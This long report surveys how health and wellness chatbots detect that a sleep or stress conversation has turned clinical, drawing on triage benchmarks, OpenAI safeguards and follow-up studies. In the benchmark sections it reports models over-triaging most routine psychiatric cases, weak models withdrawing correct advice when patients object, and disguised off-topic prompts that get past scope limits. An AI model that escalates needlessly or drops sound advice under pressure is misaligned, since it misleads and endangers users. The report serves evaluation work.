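Deliberation helps a model apply a rule to facts it already has. A rule such as "ask about sedatives before suggesting less time in bed" would have helped the delivery driver because it requires the model to look for a missing fact. But Zhang and colleagues tested single prompts, so their results don't show whether a model would notice at the sixth message that a different rule now applies. Two-thirds of the prompts were also unsafe requests, many of them disguised to get past the rules, which is a different problem from a tired person forgetting to mention their tablets.

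### Passing the conversation to another model or a person

Reasoning takes time and money, so a company may reserve it for conversations that seem to need it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it was doing this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

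Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this routing happens message by message and that the switch is temporary. This keeps ordinary chat fast, but if a user describes a crisis and then writes, "Thanks, any tips for tonight?", the second message looks harmless and the default model may answer it. Routing also depends on another detector to recognize the problem, so a conversation that the detector misses stays with the default model.

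The safeguard can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI withdrew its automatic router for users of the free and Go plans, so the router also stopped forwarding their conversations when they showed signs of distress. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder also points to cost, since the router had raised the share of free users on reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

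Human reviewers can notice things that a model misses, but they are slow and expensive. If a clinician spent five minutes on each of the 670 alarms in the 2% example, review would take about 56 hours for every 10,000 conversations. Spring Health's two-hour limit was feasible with ten alerts in two weeks, but two hours would be too long for someone about to drive. Google's guarded AMIE avoids having to choose which cases to review by sending every case to a doctor, which a free chatbot with millions of users can't do.

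The handover is more useful if the person taking over receives what the chatbot has already collected. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, describes a randomized trial in China in which a chatbot called PreA took patients' histories and wrote reports for specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists found PreA's reports more helpful than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

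### Memory across sessions and data from wearables

A user might mention a relative's sleeping tablets in one chat and ask for sleep tips in another two weeks later. If the system has no memory of the first chat, the second looks like an ordinary wellness request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

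In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are relative to an earlier version, so they don't show how many failures remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests occasional errors. An error can affect later conversations that the user thinks are unconnected.

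The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, and they are kept only briefly, which suits an acute crisis better than a sleep disorder. Insomnia counts as chronic after three months, so a system that deletes its notes after a few weeks has to ask again how long the problem has lasted. Keeping the notes longer would help, but the company would then hold a longer health history. A reasonable compromise is to let users see, correct and delete what the chatbot has stored about their sleep.

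Data from a wristband or watch could fill other gaps. If a user writes that they are sleeping fine but their watch has recorded three hours a night since Sunday, the chatbot has good reason to ask more. But someone in a manic episode and someone with a newborn could have the same record, and the chatbot would have to ask how they feel to tell them apart. Consumer devices also infer sleep largely from movement and pulse, so they can record lying still as sleep.

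The privacy risk is high because the data are continuous. Users choose what to type, but a nightly record of sleep and heart rate may also hint at illness, drinking or nights away from home. If a company is sold, the new owner may not keep its promises about such data or about chat records. State attorneys general asked for privacy protections in any sale of Character.AI after its owner went bankrupt in 2026. A developer can limit the exposure by analyzing the data on the user's phone and passing on only a summary, such as "under five hours on four of the last seven nights," which is nearly all the chatbot needs to choose its next question.

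### Users who withhold or play down symptoms

All these designs depend on what people disclose, and people often disclose too little. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* describes an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot's help. According to StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), the researchers chose models that recognized the situation in nearly every case when given the facts directly. This accuracy did not carry over to conversations with the participants. Those models are old, but Deng and colleagues found a similar problem with current ones. For the same underlying cases, their assistants gathered fewer facts from private, hurried users than from forthcoming, well-informed ones, a gap of about 16 points out of 100.

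People may also write less when they think a machine will read their message. The University of Würzburg describes a study in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of headaches or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. Mishra (2026) reports in *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests* that those who expected a chatbot gave less detail. The reports were simulated, so people with real symptoms might make more effort.

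Others tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents had noticed her sleeplessness and anxiety but put them down to her job search. She later died. If someone in her position mentions only poor sleep to one listener and suicidal thoughts to another, neither knows the whole situation.

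A system therefore shouldn't treat every "no" as final. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a system for taking medical histories, includes a prompt that tells the model to accept a patient's denials as conclusive and never to ask the same thing in different words. This keeps the interview short but is risky with someone who plays down symptoms. Suppose the user with a 39% probability of needing an assessment denies ever dozing off at the wheel. If 60% of people who need an assessment would say the same, truthfully or not, and 95% of people who don't need one would, the probability falls only to about 29%, still far above a 10% threshold.

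Asking again can also annoy users. Participants in Spring Health's pilot complained that the chatbot kept repeating the same questions. A second question is more likely to help if it asks about a specific event rather than repeating the general one. A driver who says they aren't sleepy during the day might still answer yes to "Have you drifted out of your lane this week?"

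## How reliably systems recognize the change

A well-chosen question might reveal the delivery driver's problem, but one conversation can't show how often a system would notice such a problem. Measuring that requires a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers that researchers can put to many systems. Several medical benchmarks appeared in 2026. Some give the chatbot all the relevant facts in the first message, so they don't test whether it would ask for missing information, which was the hard part of the driver's case.

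### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use conversations that begin as the driver's did, with a request for a bedtime routine. Clinicians would agree in advance on which message turns each conversation clinical. The test would also need similar but harmless conversations, so that a system couldn't get a perfect score by sending everyone to a doctor. In these, a user might have stayed up until four for a wedding, or run out of herbal tea two days ago.

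The scoring should separate types of error, because a single accuracy figure would combine errors with very different consequences. Suppose clinicians agree that the driver's conversation turns clinical at the sixth message, when the temazepam comes up. A system that recommends professional help at that point is on time. If it waits until the eighth message, after the driver has drifted out of a lane, it is late, and if it never recommends help, it has missed the case. A system that sends the user to a clinician because of the wedding has escalated needlessly.

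Researchers should also run each conversation several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. A system that notices the temazepam nine times in ten would probably pass a single run, but it would fail one in ten users in the driver's position. Over five runs, it has about a 41% chance of failing at least once.

FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI contains a similar checklist. It proposes ten elements for testing a device, which Innolitics sets out in a table. Four of them are especially relevant here:

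- *Recognition and escalation* covers how long a system takes to escalate as an encounter develops, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it escalates too little or too much.
- *Scope maintenance* covers whether a system keeps to its intended role, including under manipulation and over many turns. Refusing too much also counts as a failure.
- *Information gathering* covers follow-up questions and whether the system settles on an explanation too early.
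- *Robustness* covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order in which facts arrive and long conversations.

A system can recognize what is happening to the user and still act outside its scope. A sleep app that overlooks the driver's withdrawal fails at recognition. If it notices the withdrawal and then writes a schedule for tapering temazepam, it has recognized the danger but gone beyond the scope of a wellness product.

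Covington points out that FDA also wants manufacturers to test the finished product, not just the model inside it. Many published tests examine the model alone, without the instructions and detectors that a company adds. FDA's paper also proposes that developers set their pass marks in advance and use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

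*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely reported test of a finished product. Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care. The test ran from January 9 to 11, according to the paper's supplementary information, so it covers ChatGPT Health in its launch month.

Clinicians wrote 60 short cases in 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 messages with one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now. According to the abstract posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the agreed answer. Some of these cases involved diabetic ketoacidosis,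 a life-threatening buildup of acids in the blood.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single message. That is a reasonable criticism of the test, but it isn't evidence that the product does better in a longer conversation.

The 52% also depends on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that only four of the 60 cases had D as their sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions. Of those 33, 28 were versions of the asthma cases.

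Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of all 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. When a model answered in prose, two AI judges converted its main recommendation into a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
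|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The under-triage rate for the same models on the same four emergencies therefore ranged from 17% to 50%. When answering in prose, the models typically told the person with signs of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges often recorded C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

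A model can score better when it answers in prose than when it picks a lettered option. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 multiple-choice runs, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 runs where it answered in its own words. Any report of a rate from such a test should therefore describe the answer format.

This doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. Their main comparison also used only one of the 16 versions of each case. On that version, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of the four emergencies, so nearly all of its failures came from the other 15 versions.

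Some versions contained an anchoring cue, a remark that suggests an answer before the model has assessed the symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of the 16 versions of the asthma emergency and 9 of the 16 versions of the ketoacidosis emergency, and its results varied most when the cue was present. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. People who attribute their symptoms to stress give a similar cue, so this weakness could matter a great deal in wellness conversations.

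### Tests of mental health and breathing problems

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test and closer to the subject of stress. It used 112 psychiatric cases, including anxiety, mania and drug withdrawal. For each case, the models received one message with every relevant fact and chose either routine care or assessment within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately.

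The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The trials reused only 28 emergency cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. In all 23, the model recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. The models often recognized that the person was deteriorating severely, but justified the delay by noting that there was no suicidal intent or violence, which are also absent in the driver's withdrawal.

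But 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The models over-triaged 54% of routine cases, in which self-care or an already planned appointment would have been enough, and 80% of cases that needed assessment within a week. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more often. If a general chatbot treated stressed users the same way, it would tell many people having a bad week that they need prompt medical care.

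Part of this problem may be fairly easy to fix. The models mostly ranked the cases in the right order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers adjusted those lines for each model, accuracy improved and the models did not miss more emergencies. The researchers tested the adjustment only on new wordings of the same cases, so it might work less well on new ones.

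The models gave very consistent results when sent the same message three times. But their stated confidence was nearly useless for flagging errors, because it was high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

Under-triage can also be the more common error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, compared three more recent chatbots. Among 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. Across all 150 of its responses, Grok under-triaged 20 and over-triaged 11. A developer who made every model less cautious to correct the over-triage in the psychiatric results could therefore make some of them more dangerous for someone who is short of breath.

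### Conversations with simulated patients

Testing whether a chatbot finds out what it needs to know requires letting it ask questions. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *PatientAgentBench*, an Amazon benchmark in which ten models each held 1,200 conversations with patients simulated by another language model. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns, with a maximum of 15. Each model saw the patient's medical record but not the story behind the visit, and it could book appointments, request refills and contact a doctor.

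Two AI graders scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with 3 as the pass mark. The triage score measured whether the assistant asked relevant questions, connected the symptoms and recommended the right level of care. The clinical safety score covered issues such as drug interactions and urgent symptoms.

| Model | Passed on triage | Passed on clinical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% |
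| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32% | 56% |

Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The most common failure in triage was recommending care without asking enough questions, especially when the request looked administrative. Vatanparvar and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks to change pharmacies but has suicidal thoughts on record and worsening symptoms. Assistants often just processed such requests. Similarly, nothing in a request for a bedtime routine prompts a medical question.

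The patient's manner also had a large effect on triage scores, which fell when the simulated patient was skeptical, stoic or terse. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, averaging 0.79 points lower with the hardest personality than with the easiest. Some of the weakest models withdrew a correct recommendation when the patient objected. A stoic user who plays down breathing pauses might therefore get a worse answer than an anxious user with the same problem.

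The pass rates probably overstate the models' performance, because graders gave a 4 by default when a case barely tested a quality, so routine cases counted as passes. The two graders were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also ranked first and second overall. The researchers hid the models' names, but an AI grader may still favor writing that resembles its own.

In another experiment, the team gave the assistant instructions about clinical screening and safety, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every quality. This is encouraging because the team did not have to change the model. But they wrote the instructions after studying the failures on this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other conversations.

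PatientAgentBench is the most realistic of these tests, but it makes recognition of the clinical shift harder to measure by requiring simulated patients to lead with their most pressing concern. The delivery driver did the opposite, as would anyone who doesn't realize that a detail matters.

### Conversations written in advance

Other benchmarks give the model a finished transcript to continue or judge. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Vatanparvar and colleagues note that only 14% of those criteria are reusable across conversations. A successor, HealthBench Professional, adds deliberately difficult cases and physicians' review of the criteria. A fixed transcript can test whether a model responds well at one point in a conversation, but not whether it would have gotten the user to mention the temazepam earlier,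 because the user's messages don't depend on what the model asks.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) compares how well models identify medical recommendations with how well they follow them. Tan, Dai and colleagues extracted 32,155 recommendations from medical guidelines and generated a conversation around each. In one task, a model had to identify the recommendation that the conversation illustrated. In another, it had to continue the conversation, and a grader checked whether its response followed the recommendation.

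All eight models identified recommendations more often than they followed them. GPT-5 identified 79% and followed 63%, while DeepSeek-R1 identified 90% and followed 50%. The gap may partly overstate the models' failures, since a reply can be sensible without matching the chosen guideline. The newest of these models dates from August 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, they suggest that a model may identify the danger of stopping a benzodiazepine suddenly but fail to act on it when a tired user mentions running out.

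Models have also done poorly in longer conversations about mental health. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe MindEval, a 2025 benchmark in which models act as therapists for simulated patients over 20 to 40 turns. Every leading model scored below 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. MindEval grades the quality of the therapy, so a low score doesn't mean a model missed a danger.

### What OpenAI reports about its own models

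OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Both skills are among the most important when a conversation turns from wellness to medical concerns.

Independent results for closely related models are mixed. ChatGPT-5.5 did best of the three chatbots on breathing problems. In PatientAgentBench, GPT-5.5 passed the triage assessment less often than the older GPT-5.4, although its average triage score was slightly higher. Neither result directly tests OpenAI's announcement, because the company may configure GPT-5.5 Instant differently.

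OpenAI's earlier figures for sensitive conversations are hard to interpret because they are relative. The 39% improvement for suicide and self-harm could mean a rise in safe responses from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. In the first case, about 30% of responses would still be unsafe, so developers should publish the failure rate as well as the improvement.

### Staying in scope is a different skill

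A company might try to avoid the problem by telling its sleep app to refuse anything medical. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such limits. The researchers gave each model 21 narrow roles and asked it questions inside and outside each one. The off-topic questions came from general knowledge exams, and a language model also rewrote each of them to look relevant to the role.

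On average, the 20 openly downloadable models failed to refuse 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 71% of the disguised ones. Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters accepted 99% of legitimate questions and refused 99% of plain off-topic ones, but only 29% of the disguised ones. Its overall score was still 78 out of 100, because the formula first averages the two refusal rates, which gives 64%, and then combines the result with the acceptance rate:

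2 × 99 × 64 / (99 + 64) ≈ 78

Two of the models show the trade-off between refusing disguised questions and answering legitimate ones. Llama-3.3 accepted nearly every legitimate question but refused only 4% of disguised ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of disguised questions but also more than a quarter of legitimate ones. Reminding a model of its instructions helped considerably, raising Llama-3.3's score by up to 41%.

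These results are relevant to a sleep app because a wellness request can easily contain a medical question, as in "What bedtime should I aim for while I come off temazepam?" But Lei and colleagues tested single questions that were deliberately disguised, not gradual drift over a conversation. Refusal is also the wrong measure of success once a conversation turns clinical, because an app that answers the temazepam question with "I can only discuss sleep habits" stays in scope but leaves the user in danger.

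### How close the tests come to the clinical shift

| Test | What the system receives | What the researchers score | Newest models or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | One message with all the facts | Urgency of the advice | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | One message with all the facts | Urgency of the advice | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Lei and colleagues | One question | Refusal of off-topic questions | Models from 2025 |
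| Tan and colleagues | A transcript | Whether the reply follows a guideline | GPT-5 |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | A live conversation with a simulated patient | Questions asked and advice given, over the whole conversation | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Areias and colleagues | A simulated conversation | The turn at which the system flags a risk | Sword Health's risk detector |

Of the six tests, only Sword Health's recorded when a system detected a change, and its detector covered only self-harm and harm to others. None reports how soon a system detects that an ordinary conversation about sleep or stress has become clinical for another reason, such as apnea or sedative withdrawal.

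The rate for such conversations therefore has to be inferred. The models in the psychiatric test recognized about 94% of emergencies when a message contained all the facts. The four best models in PatientAgentBench, which had to ask for the facts, handled triage adequately in 76% to 88% of conversations. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but both are consistent with the Oxford trial, in which models that recognized medical scenarios on their own did much worse with members of the public. Current systems seem to be worse at gathering the facts than at judging them.

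The models also change faster than the research. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed trials in August 2026, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used. None of the six tests includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Deng and colleagues did test GPT-6 Sol, and it scored low on covering the necessary questions, which suggests that newer models may still ask too little.

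A newer model isn't always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions in four model families. The share of emergencies that the model recognized rose in two families, stayed the same in one and fell in one. Each change was only one or two cases out of 28, so the differences may be chance, but they don't show steady progress.

### Whether clinicians agree on the answer

All these rates depend on clinicians agreeing on the right answer, and they often disagree. In the psychiatric study, 50 clinicians rated the cases independently, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level of urgency 63% of the time. At least three-quarters of them agreed on a level for only 62 of the 112 cases. In nearly all the other cases, they were split between two neighboring levels.

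Clinicians agreed less in the middle of the scale, where the models also did worst. Some of the models' apparent errors there may be on cases that clinicians would disagree about. But when Weilnhammer and colleagues used only the cases with clear agreement, the models still did worst on assessment within a week, so disagreement among clinicians doesn't fully explain the result.

A single physician can also disagree with a benchmark's official answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 contested replies and say what advice would have been appropriate. The physician's choice fell within the official range for only six.

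Timing is no easier to agree on, as the psychologists' differing choices in the Sword Health study showed. Conversations like the driver's would be better scored against a range of turns. A test could accept escalation from the third message, when a cautious clinician might act, through the sixth, and count anything after that as late. It would still need to treat an emergency referral at the third message as excessive.

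### AI graders and simulated users

Clinicians would take too long to read 12,000 conversations, so researchers use AI graders and have clinicians check a sample. In PatientAgentBench, eight clinicians scored parts of a sample of 75 conversations. The AI graders came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on which quality was being scored. On triage, they did so in 84% of cases, while two clinicians came within one point of each other in 70%.

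Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since one point can separate a pass from a fail. On clinical safety, the AI graders scored conversations almost a full point lower than the clinicians did. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness desirable in health care. But it also makes a low score weaker evidence of danger, and tuning a chatbot to score well with these graders could make it escalate too readily.

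AI graders do better when the task is narrower. In a second version of the psychiatric test, an AI grader read one-sentence recommendations and recorded the timeframe each gave for seeking care. It matched human coders 82% of the time, about as often as the coders matched each other. Checking whether a chatbot recommended an appointment by the sixth message is a similarly narrow task, so an AI grader could probably do it well once clinicians had set the acceptable range of turns for the recommendation.

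Simulated users are harder to validate. Clinicians rated the realism of PatientAgentBench's conversations at 4.78 out of 5, although some of the simulated patients used clinical jargon. Even natural-sounding conversations can be unrepresentative. More than half of the patients had a cooperative personality, and each patient's personality stayed the same throughout, whereas a real user may become more anxious after bad news. In the psychiatric test, the messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, whereas the driver's most important message was a few sentences long.

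Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a simpler alternative: researchers write the patient's answers in advance and reveal each one only when the chatbot asks for it. In a sleep version, the temazepam would come up only if the chatbot asked about medicines, and the lane drifting only if it asked about driving. Every system would get the same answers to the same questions, and researchers could count how many turns each one took to discover the danger. The script would have to cover unexpected questions, and it wouldn't represent users who volunteer important facts, so researchers would still need some conversations with real people.

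## What the chatbot should do once the problem is clinical

Finding out that a user stops breathing at night is useful only if the chatbot's reply leads the user to act on it. One user might ask a wellness chatbot for a better bedtime routine and mention that their partner hears their breathing stop, which is a red flag for sleep apnea. Another might ask how to stay productive at work and add that they have slept three hours a night since Sunday and feel fantastic, which is a red flag for mania.

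### Five replies to the same disclosure

| Reply | Suspected sleep apnea | Possible mania |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with general tips | "Get up at the same time every day and avoid coffee after lunch." | "Do your hardest work in the morning and take short breaks." |
| Ask a clarifying question | "Have you ever dozed off without meaning to, for example while driving?" | "Is this unusual for you, and are you spending more or taking more risks than you normally do?" |
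| Suggest evaluation without naming a condition | "It may be helpful to talk to a health professional about your sleep." | "It may be helpful to talk to a health professional about this change in your sleep." |
| Name the likely condition and direct the user to care | "Pauses in breathing can be a sign of sleep apnea. Ask your doctor about a sleep test, and don't drive when you feel sleepy." | "Sleeping very little and still feeling full of energy can be a sign of mania. Please contact a doctor today, and tell someone you trust." |
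| Refuse | "I can't discuss medical problems." | "I can't discuss mental health." |

Continuing to give wellness tips is probably the worst choice, because a friendly, unworried answer implies that the remark about breathing didn't matter. A user who gets a refusal at least learns that the subject is beyond the chatbot, but not whether to look for help elsewhere or how soon.

A clarifying question is more valuable for the second user than for the first. Three hours of sleep could have an ordinary explanation, such as a deadline, and the answer might change the advice completely. The partner's remark about breathing justifies an assessment whatever the first user says next, so the answer to a question about driving would only change how urgent it is. The user may also close the app without answering. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage, suggests that the best reply to a vague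 symptom may be a targeted question with a brief safety precaution, rather than a long answer that mixes self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. That seems right for a tired reader, and *CARE-Bench* cites a finding that 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy.

Chatbots already do something close to suggesting a professional without naming a condition. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the mental health treatments that language models recommend, with 2,337 responses for each combination of user and request. When the user was a patient, the share of responses that advised consulting a professional ranged from 87.3% for requests about apps to 99.6% for requests about medication. Reminders that the chatbot is not a doctor were much rarer, at 5.8% for apps and 27.7% for medication. The advice to consult a professional may have been sensible in most cases, but a user who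 sees it in nearly every answer can't tell from it that their latest message was more serious than the others.

The chatbot can name apnea immediately to the user with breathing pauses, which gives them a term to look up and a test to ask about. Naming mania is less clearly useful to the second user, because someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and reject the label. They would find it harder to dispute that they have slept three hours a night since Sunday. The chatbot should probably begin with that change in sleep, ask its question and urge same-day contact with a doctor, mentioning mania only as one possible explanation.

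### Whether the notice rule should apply to conversation

FDA's general wellness policy fits the third reply much better than the fourth, because a wellness product that suggests seeing a professional may not name a disease or call a result abnormal. The user with breathing pauses may need to hear both of those things. If they see the pauses as a nuisance for their partner, a polite suggestion to discuss their sleep gives them little reason to book an appointment.

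FDA placed the rule among its provisions for sensing products, so extending it to a conversation is an inference, even if the rule also covers other products, as an FDA official indicated. A company that breaks the rule has not necessarily broken the law, since its product may still qualify for enforcement discretion on another basis.

The best argument for extending the rule is that a chatbot usually has weaker evidence than a sensor. If a wristband may not name tachycardia after measuring a fast heart rate for several days, it seems odd to let a chatbot name apnea because of one secondhand remark. A wellness label would also mean little if a product could carry it and still routinely match users' symptoms to diseases. And naming the wrong disease can do harm. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* lists harms that researchers have discussed for automated screening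 results, including misdiagnosis, mistreatment and psychological distress.

The best argument against extending the rule to chatbots is that the user has already reported the symptom, whereas a wristband's notice introduces a worry that the wearer didn't have. "Pauses in breathing can be a sign of sleep apnea" is general information that appears in health encyclopedias. Unlike someone reading a wristband's notice, the user can also ask why they should see a professional, and the chatbot would then have to evade the question or break the rule.

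Applying the guidance literally to conversation would also have absurd results in an emergency. The same part of the guidance disqualifies products with prompts that recommend specific clinical action, so a wellness chatbot couldn't tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. FDA is very unlikely to want this, since its discussion paper on generative AI counts too little escalation as an error.

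The case against extending the rule is stronger, at least for red flags. A company could reasonably keep the rule for weak signals, such as a few nights of poor sleep, where naming a disorder would mostly worry the user.

A cautious company can also improve on the bland notice without having the chatbot name a disease or call anything abnormal. The chatbot could write, "You said your partner hears your breathing stop. It may be helpful to tell a health professional exactly that." A doctor who hears that detail will recognize its importance. The message would not persuade everyone to make an appointment, but it would make those who go less likely to mention only tiredness.

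### Whether people follow the advice

*CARE-Bench* cites KFF polling in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot's referral could therefore influence that decision. But most of the evidence on whether people follow these referrals comes from what they say they intend to do.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compared an older version of an AI triage tool, which used a structured questionnaire, with a newer version built on a large language model. After receiving advice, some users answered a survey about what they planned to do.

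| Advice given | Intended to follow it, older tool | Intended to follow it, newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Care for yourself at home | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| See a doctor routinely | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Go to the emergency room | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

People were far more willing to accept reassurance than a referral. If they behave as they say, most people a chatbot wrongly reassures will stay at home and most people it wrongly refers will ignore the referral, which is a reason to worry more about missed cases than false alarms. The newer tool did better on the most and least urgent cases, but not on those that need an ordinary appointment, as suspected apnea usually does.

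The comparison between the tools is weak, because 31.2% of the newer tool's users answered the survey and only 5.9% of the older tool's did. People who went straight to the hospital may also have skipped the survey. Some of those who decided against the emergency room may have planned to see a doctor the next morning rather than go without care.

Other studies give quite different figures. *Exploring Laypersons' Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* cites research on another app in which 75% of users intended to follow advice to contact their family doctor during the day, and 67% to follow advice on self-care. How often people actually follow the advice probably depends heavily on the app, the symptoms and how easily they can get an appointment. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that people in experiments were less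 willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It also notes that this research largely measures what people intend to do.

*Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* surveyed 606 users of a triage line for sick children. Of those told to go to the emergency department, 84.1% went. Of those told to see a primary care doctor, only 23.3% did. Most of the others chose a telemedicine consultation, and the rest went to the emergency department. Parents with a sick child are more motivated than someone who came for sleep tips, so we shouldn't expect a wellness chatbot to achieve the 84.1% rate. The low figure for primary care is more relevant, and suggests that people often disregard a routine referral even when it comes from a medical service, perhaps because another option is quicker.

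Two trials in mental health followed people after the advice, with discouraging results. The German DISCOVER trial recruited adults online who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* describes how they were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw only a thank-you note. Another saw its screening result, advice to seek professional help, brief information about depression and a list of recommended treatments. The third saw a version adapted to each person's symptoms, preferred kind of specialist and health insurer. According to *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, the feedback neither reduced the severity of depression nor led to sufficient care.

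Like the fourth reply in the table, the feedback in DISCOVER identified a likely condition and directed people to care, and it was more detailed than most chatbot referrals. One message on a screen evidently isn't enough for many people with depression, and depression itself makes it hard to arrange an appointment. The result may not fully apply to a chatbot discussing apnea, since a chatbot can answer objections and raise the matter again a week later, and apnea doesn't have the same stigma. But a developer shouldn't assume that a well-written referral is enough.

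Letting people try part of a treatment might work better, because it may make them more willing to seek the rest. *The effect of web based depression interventions on self reported help seeking* (Christensen, Leach et al., 2006) describes a trial that randomly assigned 414 people with symptoms of depression to a website with information about depression, a website that taught cognitive behavioral therapy skills, or a control condition. The information site did not increase the use of evidence-based treatments, and its users turned to friends and family less often. Users of the skills site reported seeking more cognitive behavioral therapy, as well as more massage and exercise. A chatbot could apply this to insomnia by teaching one safe technique and explaining that a full course of therapy exists. This wouldn't work for apnea or mania, because neither has a treatment that people can usefully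 try part of at home.

The Chinese hospital trial of a pre-visit chatbot recorded the care that patients received, but all of them had already booked a visit, so it can't show whether a chatbot gets people to make an appointment. Chen and colleagues also found that younger patients, men, employed patients and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, so even a good result might not apply to everyone.

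### Whether naming a condition changes what people do

In interviews for *That's just Future Medicine*, users of symptom checkers said that whether they followed the advice depended partly on which diseases the app listed. Their reasons for following it included severe or urgent diseases, plausible results and fear. A notice that doesn't name a condition gives users no disease to assess for severity, urgency or plausibility.

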